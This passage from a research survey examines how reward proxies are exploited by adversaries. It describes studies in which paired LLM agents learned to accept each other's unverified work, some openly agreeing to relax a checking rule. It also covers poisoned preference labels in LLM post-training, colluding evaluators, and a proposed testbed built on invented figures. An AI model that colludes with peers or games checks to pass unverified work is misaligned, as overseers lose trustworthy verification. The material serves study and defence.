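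The agents obeyed the rule in the first episode, then learned from the feedback that their rejections were usually wrong. Although no one had told them to break the rule, many wrote private notes that relaxed it and accepted soon afterwards. With the 27-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues studied, both agents accepted in 65% of episodes. Among the ten models in Shi and colleagues' data, the rate ranged from 14% to 85% on the same tasks.

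Penalising mistakes doesn't easily fix this. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work loses a further λ. Accepting work without evidence still has a higher expected score than rejecting it unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the work is good. That threshold is about 11 when p = 0.87 and 36 when p = 0.95, so the penalty has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks.

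Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward based on evidence. An agent with the complete log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. An agent without the complete log lost a point for accepting and scored zero for rejecting. Joint acceptance fell from 65% to 1% of episodes, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. Fixed rules computed this reward from the records, so the colluding agents' verdicts never served as the training reward.

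These agents may not be colluding. They share a payoff, but the comparison between 10p and 10(1 − p) doesn't depend on the other agent's verdict, so each would gain by accepting even if its peer always rejected. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that rarely accepted without the log. The untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, close to its 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. Two agents that learn the same lesson separately would produce most of this behaviour.

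Research on pricing faces a similar problem. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) simulated sellers that used identical learning algorithms. When the algorithm was deterministic and the market had no noise, the sellers made the same moves at the same time and learned to charge the maximum price. They all profited at the buyers' expense, but learning in the same way was enough to produce this result.

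*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how much the partner matters in the peer-checking game. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs after their second joint acceptance, then changed one thing at a time. When a fresh agent replaced one partner and the rewards stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The fresh agents never did. The GPT and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their old partners (88% and 100%), so the partner had some influence. Some DeepSeek and Gemini pairs had also openly agreed in their messages to relax the rule, which is coordination in the ordinary sense. None of the GPT pairs had, so parallel learning seems to describe them better.

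Intact pairs still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes (models in the same order as above) after Cahyono told them that the rewards had stopped. Pairs that had never received a reward did not start the behaviour. Erasing both agents' memories ended it in every pair. An experimenter who only stopped rewarding a group of judges could therefore mistake collusion for honest error.

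### Colluders who supply the reward

No published experiment seems to train a policy on the scores of colluding evaluators, though each of the studies above contains some of the parts such an experiment would need.

| Study | Agents share a payoff | Their scores train a policy | True reward known | Source of the joint behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | No | Yes | Yes | Errors that the policy found |
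| Guerra and colleagues | No | No | Only for reference answers | Other people's views |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Instructed in some runs, uninstructed in others |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Emerged from feedback |
| Cahyono | Yes, until the reward stops | No | Yes | Emerged from feedback |

Work on false labels comes close to modelling collusion. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, one attacker corrupts the examples for a model's first round of fine-tuning and another corrupts the preference labels for a later round. The first attack almost never succeeded if the later training was clean. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the examples and up to 1% of the labels, the combined attack succeeded nearly every time. Success rates were similarly high when the policy trained on a poisoned reward model. The two attacks reinforce each other, but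 neither attacker has a payoff or decides anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues' theory gives labellers payoffs, but its guarantee against lying applies to one labeller at a time, not to a group that lies together.

The closest match is a theory of bandits whose arms are agents. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) model a learner who picks an arm, which then receives a private reward and chooses how much to pass on to the learner and how much to keep. The learner sees only the amount passed on.

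Suppose arm 1 receives 1 whenever the learner picks it, and arm 2 receives 0.8. If the arms compete, arm 1 can pass on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, which arm 2 can't match, so the learner picks arm 1 almost every time. If both arms pass on nothing, the learner has no reason to prefer either and picks each about half the time.

| | Arm 1 keeps per round | Arm 2 keeps per round | Learner receives per round |
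|---|---|---|---|
| Arms compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Arms collude | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The arms are better off colluding, and they can enforce the arrangement even if each sees only which arm the learner picks. If the learner starts to favour one arm, the others pass on their full rewards to win the learner back. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm with low regret in the adversarial bandit problem, there is some set of rewards for which such a scheme leaves the learner with almost nothing per round. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to arms that can't see the whole history but can send each other messages.

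The learner's true reward is whatever the arms pass on, so this isn't quite a failure of a proxy. The arms withhold value, whereas a colluding judge would misreport it. The theorem also shows only that the arms have a collusive strategy from which none could gain much by departing, not that arms learning by trial and error would find it.

The learner can do better by making the arms bid. In Braverman and colleagues' alternative, the learner first asks each arm for its average reward, with payments that make honesty the best reply. It then requires the best arm to hand over the second-highest average every round, and drops that arm for good if it ever hands over less. In the example, the learner would again receive about 0.8 per round. But the learner does all its learning at the start, so the method fails if the arms' rewards change over time. Braverman and colleagues suspect that a learner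 that kept updating its estimates would give the arms a new chance to collude.

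## How can a testbed show that an adversary is at work?

A testbed can show that an adversary is at work by changing what benefits a suspected agent and checking whether the proxy's error changes to match. No published experiment seems to do this while training a policy on the suspect's labels. The design below is therefore a proposal, though most of its parts come from published work.

Suppose the booking app trains on preference labels, and a tenth of them come from a sponsor who earns a fee for every seafront restaurant the app books. The app has begun booking many mediocre seafront restaurants, and the experimenter wants to know whether the sponsor is responsible.

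### Three quantities to record

The experimenter records the proxy reward, the true reward and the sponsor's payoff. A gold-reward-model testbed already has the two rewards, so the experimenter only needs to add the payoff. Manheim's notation can represent this payoff because it gives every agent i a separate metric M_i and goal G_i, and Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate each labeller's own return as well as the average.

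If the experimenter didn't measure the sponsor's payoff, the sponsor's gain would look like ordinary overoptimisation. The experimenter also needs the true reward to tell whether that gain harmed the users, and the proxy reward to check whether the app still does well by the measure it trained on, since an app that had failed to learn would also make bad bookings.

The true reward has to leave out the sponsor's fee and come from a source that the sponsor can't influence. There must also be room for it to fall. Zhou gives a formula for this in the case of a judge that accepts or rejects answers. If a is the share of correct answers, then

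acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected),

which can't exceed 1 − a. For Zhou's model, this limit was 79 points when it could not reason at length and 16 points in a test where it could, which helps explain why training opened a much smaller gap in the second case. If the booking app almost always found a good restaurant, even a determined sponsor would have little effect.

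Exploitation should raise the payoff and lower the true reward while the proxy reward holds steady. A lucky sponsor would produce the same results, so the experimenter needs comparisons to tell exploitation from luck.

### Moving the fee

The most important comparison moves the fee from seafront restaurants to rooftop ones and tells the sponsor about it. If the app switches to mediocre rooftop restaurants, the error depended on the fee. If it keeps booking seafront ones, the error came from somewhere else, such as a quirk in the honest labels. The two groups should be equally common and equally good, so that neither is an easier target. The measure is

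F = (seafront share of bookings when seafront pays) − (seafront share when rooftop pays).

F should be close to zero for any error that doesn't depend on the fee.

This comparison applies the definition of agency from *Discovering Agents*. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on a policy, which it can adapt to, from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. The experimenter can make both kinds of change. If the experimenter secretly moves the fee after the sponsor has handed in its labels, the error should stay with the seafront restaurants. If the error moves to the rooftops anyway, something other than the sponsor's decisions must be letting the fee affect the app, perhaps a fault in the code.

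Comparing two fees is safer than comparing a fee with no fee. When Højmark and colleagues gave an early o3 checkpoint documents about its grader, the model broke its promises much less often than before, whether the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty or task completion. They suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient. Comparing one set with no documents would have mixed this side effect with the effect of what the grader was said to reward. Paying a sponsor could also have side effects, such as more careful labelling, but these should largely cancel out if both conditions include a fee.

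If the sponsor is a language model, it may also recognise the test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues used training to change their models' beliefs. When they instead used the prompt to tell GPT-5.5 about a conflict between the grader and users, it took this for a test and submitted the code that users wanted. A sponsor that learned of its fee from a prompt might label honestly for the same reason, or might cheat because it inferred that it was meant to play a villain. Training the sponsor on its actual payoff should make both reactions less likely.

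Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into an algorithm that finds agents from experimental data, but it could miss this sponsor. In their example of how the algorithm can fail, a red agent and a blue agent each make a choice that affects the other's utility, and the algorithm misclassifies the red agent's choice as chance. The sponsor is in the red agent's position if the experimenter models only the labels, the booking and the two payoffs, because the labels change the app's reward and the booking changes the fee. Adding the training step to the model should solve this, since the labels would then affect the fee through the trained app and its booking. The algorithm also merges agents that share a payoff, so it couldn't distinguish two colluding sponsors from one sponsor with two accounts.

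### Ruling out noise, habit and motion

Wrong labels can do damage even if no one chose them. To measure how much, the experimenter replaces the sponsor's errors with similar random ones. For every label the sponsor reversed, the experimenter restores the honest label and reverses the label on another randomly chosen pair with about the same difference in true reward. The number and size of the errors stay the same, but they no longer favour anyone. If the app still books just as many seafront restaurants, the sponsor's choice of labels made no difference. If it books fewer, the errors must have been aimed at something, although a software fault that always favoured the seafront would have the same effect.

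The sponsor might also sincerely prefer seafront restaurants. The experimenter can test this by hiding how the proxy is used, for example by letting the sponsor believe that its labels go to an archive. The sponsor still gets its fee but no longer has a reason to think that lying would help, so if it went on favouring seafront restaurants, it would be acting from taste or habit. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm includes a similar check: if the mouse knew that its choice of direction no longer affected where it ended up, it should stop responding to the location of the cheese.

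Freezing the proxy after the sponsor's intervention shows whether the harm depends on continued changes. A policy can do badly just because its target keeps changing, as the principal did when followers with slightly different maps kept redirecting it. If the app's bookings are just as bad under a frozen proxy, continued changes didn't cause the harm.

The last comparison refits the proxy twice from the same starting point, using the same new pairs from the app. The gold model labels the pairs for one refit, and the sponsor labels its usual tenth for the other. Kleine Buening and colleagues' theory also compares honest and strategic labellers by keeping the examples fixed and changing only the labels. If an error disappears after the gold-labelled refit but returns after the sponsor's, the sponsor is restoring it. If it returns after both, the training process alone can explain it, as with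 the stacked questions that came back in the Dynalize experiment.

The next table gives the pattern to expect from each cause alone. In the drift and honest refitting columns, the sponsor has a fee but labels honestly. In the random error column, the sponsor labels carelessly.

| Comparison | Drift | Honest refitting | Random error | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the fee | No change | No change | No change | Error moves to the new target |
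| Replace the sponsor's errors with random ones | No change | No change | No change | Error loses its target and the payoff falls |
| Hide how the proxy is used | No change | No change | No change | Error shrinks |
| Freeze the proxy | No further drift | Remaining errors go uncorrected | No change | Error persists |
| Refit with honest labels or the sponsor's | Both help equally | Both help equally | Honest labels help more, and new errors fall anywhere | Honest labels remove the error and the sponsor's restore it |

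Freezing stops both a source that drifts and a source that responds to the policy, so it can't separate the two. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, which suggests a way to separate them. An experimenter can bring back an early version of the app and let the reward source respond to it again. If the response differs from the original by more than chance would explain, something other than the app has changed. That could be drift or a sponsor that has learned new tactics in the meantime.

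### A worked example with invented numbers

A testbed could simulate a city with 1,000 restaurants, including 100 on the seafront and 100 on rooftops. A gold model scores the user's enjoyment of each from 0 to 10. The proxy trains on 10,000 pairs, 9,000 labelled by the gold model and 1,000 by the sponsor. The sponsor is a separate small policy. Before the measured run, it practises for 200 rounds. In each round, it labels pairs, the app trains on them and the sponsor collects its fees.

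The experiment has eight arms with 20 random seeds each, for 160 runs. A seed determines the city, the pairs and the starting weights, and every arm uses the same 20 seeds. The sponsor trains from scratch for each seed so that the runs don't all depend on what a single sponsor happened to learn. Each run ends with 100 evenings of bookings, and the sponsor earns one point for every booking of the rewarded type. The experimenter rescales the proxies to have the same average and spread on a fixed set of restaurants.

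All the results in this table are invented. The fee is for seafront restaurants except where the table says otherwise.

| Arm | Seafront bookings | Rooftop bookings | Proxy reward | True reward | Sponsor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels only | 12 | 11 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 12 |
| Fee for seafront, proxy frozen | 46 | 8 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 46 |
| Fee for rooftop, proxy frozen | 9 | 44 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 44 |
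| Random errors | 13 | 12 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 13 |
| Use of the proxy hidden | 14 | 11 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 14 |
| Sponsor relabels during training | 51 | 7 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 51 |
| Refit with honest labels | 13 | 11 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 13 |
| Refit with the sponsor's labels | 45 | 8 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 45 |

Moving the fee cuts seafront bookings from 46 to 9, so F is 37 points. If this difference varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 seeds would give a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, and would be more than enough to detect it. If the true difference were only 3 points, the experimenter would need nearly 90 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level.

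The sponsor lowers the true reward by 1.1 points, and the same amount of random error lowers it by 0.4, so noise alone would account for a little over a third of the damage. Letting the sponsor relabel throughout training lowers the reward by only another 0.2 points, so most of the harm occurs even with a fixed proxy. The honest refit removes nearly all of the damage, but refitting with the sponsor's labels brings it back.

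Other results would have suggested that the sponsor was not an adversary. If the app had still made 46 seafront bookings when the rooftops paid, the cause would probably have been the city or the honest labels. If hiding the use of the proxy had left 44 seafront bookings, the sponsor would have appeared to like the seafront for its own sake.

### A refit reward model adapts too

Adaptation alone does not show that an adversary is at work, because a reward model also adapts when its designers refit it to the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues did this in every round without creating an adversary.

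Kenton and colleagues analyse a system with the same structure, known as an actor-critic. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward. If the critic's score for the chosen action is Y and the actual reward is R, the critic's utility is

−(R − Y)².

By their definition, the actor and the critic are two agents with different utilities. The critic adapts, since its advice would change if an action began to lead to a different outcome, but it adapts towards accuracy. A critic that predicts 5 for an action worth 3 has a utility of −4, and correcting the prediction to 3 raises this to 0. Correcting a prediction of 1 to 3 would raise its utility by the same amount, and its utility doesn't depend on which action the actor then picks.

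An honestly refit reward model is like the critic, with the labels in place of R. Changing the sponsor's fee would not affect it, but if the experimenter changed which restaurants the users enjoyed, its scores would follow the new tastes after the next refit. The sponsor would respond to the fee and ignore the tastes. Changing the tastes would also expose a saboteur who earns no fee and just wants the app to fail, because the saboteur would start promoting whatever the users now disliked most. An experimenter who doesn't know what a suspect wants should therefore change the fee and the tastes separately.

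A system can be harmful even if its reward model aims only for accuracy. Kenton and colleagues point out that someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would conclude that nothing in the system was trying to influence the environment. But the actor and critic together do try to influence it, because the critic's predictions steer the actor towards higher rewards.

### Is a scripted adversary enough?

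The simplest way to build a sponsor is to write a script that always labels the seafront restaurant as better. A script that reverses the same labels as a learned sponsor will produce the same proxy and the same app, so it is enough for measuring how much damage a particular set of false labels does. Most experiments with poisoned labels work this way.

The script can't adapt when the fee changes, though, so it looks like an honest mistake under the fee test. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adjust, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, a trained and frozen reinforcement learning policy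 is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process is.

In a testbed, the experimenter therefore has to move the fee and then rerun the process that produces the adversary. A learned sponsor has to retrain, and a human attacker would have to write a new script. A script that already included a line favouring rooftop restaurants when rooftops pay would pass the test only because its author had anticipated that fee, which isn't enough. The experimenter could expose it with a fee for a type of restaurant that the author hadn't thought of.

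Scripts can also make a defence look better than it is. A filter that discards labels from anyone who favours the seafront in more than 90% of cases would stop the script completely, but a sponsor that learns might discover that it can avoid the filter by favouring the seafront in only 85% of cases.

### An opponent without a proxy to exploit

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known testbed that includes an opponent. The testbed is a set of small grid-based environments, each with a reward function R, which the policy observes, and a performance function R*, which it doesn't. R corresponds to the proxy reward, and R* corresponds to the true reward because it measures what the designers want.

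In the "friend or foe" environment, the policy enters a room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the red room, a foe has predicted the policy's next choice from its past choices and put the reward in the box the policy is less likely to open. In the green room, a friend has made the same prediction and put the reward in the more likely one. In the white room, the placement is random. The best strategy against the foe is to choose at random. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C came close to this strategy. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until its built-in random exploration pushed it left or right. This stopped working well once training had reduced the exploration to 1% of moves.

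The foe makes the policy lose reward, but R and R* are identical in this environment, so the proxy has no error for the foe to exploit. The boat race from the same set does have an error in its proxy, but no opponent benefits from it. The policy gets 3 points whenever it sails onto an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R* measures its progress around the track. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth on the spot, which earned plenty of reward but completed no laps.

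The foe also has no payoff for an experimenter to move. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, wrote out a simplified version of its rule. The foe keeps an estimate p of how likely the policy is to choose each box, and after every choice it updates

p := αp + (1 − α)a,

where a is (1, 0) if the policy chose box 1 and (0, 1) if it chose box 2. It then puts the reward in the box with the lower estimate. With α = 0.8 and a starting estimate of (0.5, 0.5), choosing box 1 changes p to (0.6, 0.4), so the next reward goes into box 2.

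Gallego and colleagues wanted to train a policy that could model the foe's reasoning, so they needed to know what the foe was trying to gain. Since the foe's rule doesn't include a payoff, they assumed that the foe gained whatever the policy lost. Two other assumed payoffs gave similar results. The policy that modelled the foe as a simple learner beat the foe, while a standard learning algorithm lost to it.

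If someone rewired the boxes so that a reward placed in one appeared in the other, the adversary would keep following the same rule but would start helping the policy.

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to detect an adversary from the rewards alone. A player faces a machine with two arms, only one of which pays in each round. The player chooses at random for 1,000 rounds, then pulls one arm for 500 rounds and the other for the next 500. Both strategies use the arms about equally often, so a machine that ignores the player's strategy should pay about the same under each. In the paper's model, a parameter β sets how the machine reacts, and is zero for an indifferent machine, positive for a friendly one and negative for an adversarial one. With the paper's values, all the machines would pay in about 50% of rounds against random play. Against predictable play,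 the indifferent machine would still pay in 50%, the friendly one (β = 1) in 72%, and the adversarial ones in 28% (β = −1) and 13% (β = −2).

This test shows whether the other side reacts to the player and whether the reaction helps or hurts. It doesn't measure what the other side gains, so the drivers who jam a recommended road would look adversarial too.

With a few changes, the friend-or-foe room could test for adversarial Goodhart. Each box could carry a visible star rating as R, while R* would count what was inside. The foe could alter the stars and would earn a fee whenever the policy opened the left box or, in a second arm of the experiment, the right box. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows that adding a gap between R and R* is easy. In the original whisky-and-gold room, R and R* are the same, and a policy that drinks the whisky gains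 5 points but then moves mostly at random. The 2026 version keeps the 5 visible points and subtracts them from the hidden performance.

### The checklist applied

A full test needs an agent with its own payoff, a way for that agent to alter what the learner trains on, a separate true reward, and an experimenter who changes the agent's payoff. Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation comes at least as close to meeting these requirements as any other design. An experimenter could change the borrowers' utility function and recalculate their responses. However, the bank trains a model to predict defaults rather than a policy to optimise a reward.

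| Design | Agent with its own payoff | Can it alter the training signal? | True reward | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, fixed proxy | None | – | Gold model | A second agent |
| Son and colleagues, drifting labels | None | – | Known preferences | A second agent |
| Wolf and colleagues, repeated refitting | None | – | Gold model | A second agent |
| Baldo and colleagues, Dynalize | None | – | Estimated by judge models | A second agent |
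| DynamicRubric | Rubric generator | Yes | Estimated by benchmarks | A payoff that conflicts with the designers' goal |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges | None known | – | Gold judge, which the policy fooled | A goal besides the score |
| Højmark and colleagues, beliefs about the grader | Possibly the policy | No | Not scored | A payoff beyond the grader's approval |
| Perdomo and colleagues, credit simulation | Borrowers | Yes | Fixed outcomes | A policy, and a change of goal |
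| Mandal and colleagues, grid-world | Followers | Yes | Same as the proxy | A conflicting goal and a proxy error |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, strategic labellers | Labellers | Yes | Average return | A training run |
| Hao and Duan, radio channels | Workers | Yes | Recorded channel states | A payoff that depends on the trained model |
| Poisoned preference labels | Attacker with a fixed aim | Yes | Measured in some studies | An attacker that adapts |
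| Vote rigging on leaderboards | Simulated attacker | Rankings only | None | A true reward and a policy in training |
| Zhou, panel of judges | None | – | Known solutions | Judges with a payoff |
| Nakamura and colleagues, COLOSSEUM | Coalition | No | Joint reward | Evaluators whose scores train a policy |
| Luo and colleagues, PROVE | Paired agents | No | Known correctness | Verdicts that train a policy |
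| Leike and colleagues, friend or foe | Scripted foe with no stated payoff | Yes | Same as the proxy | A proxy error and a payoff to move |
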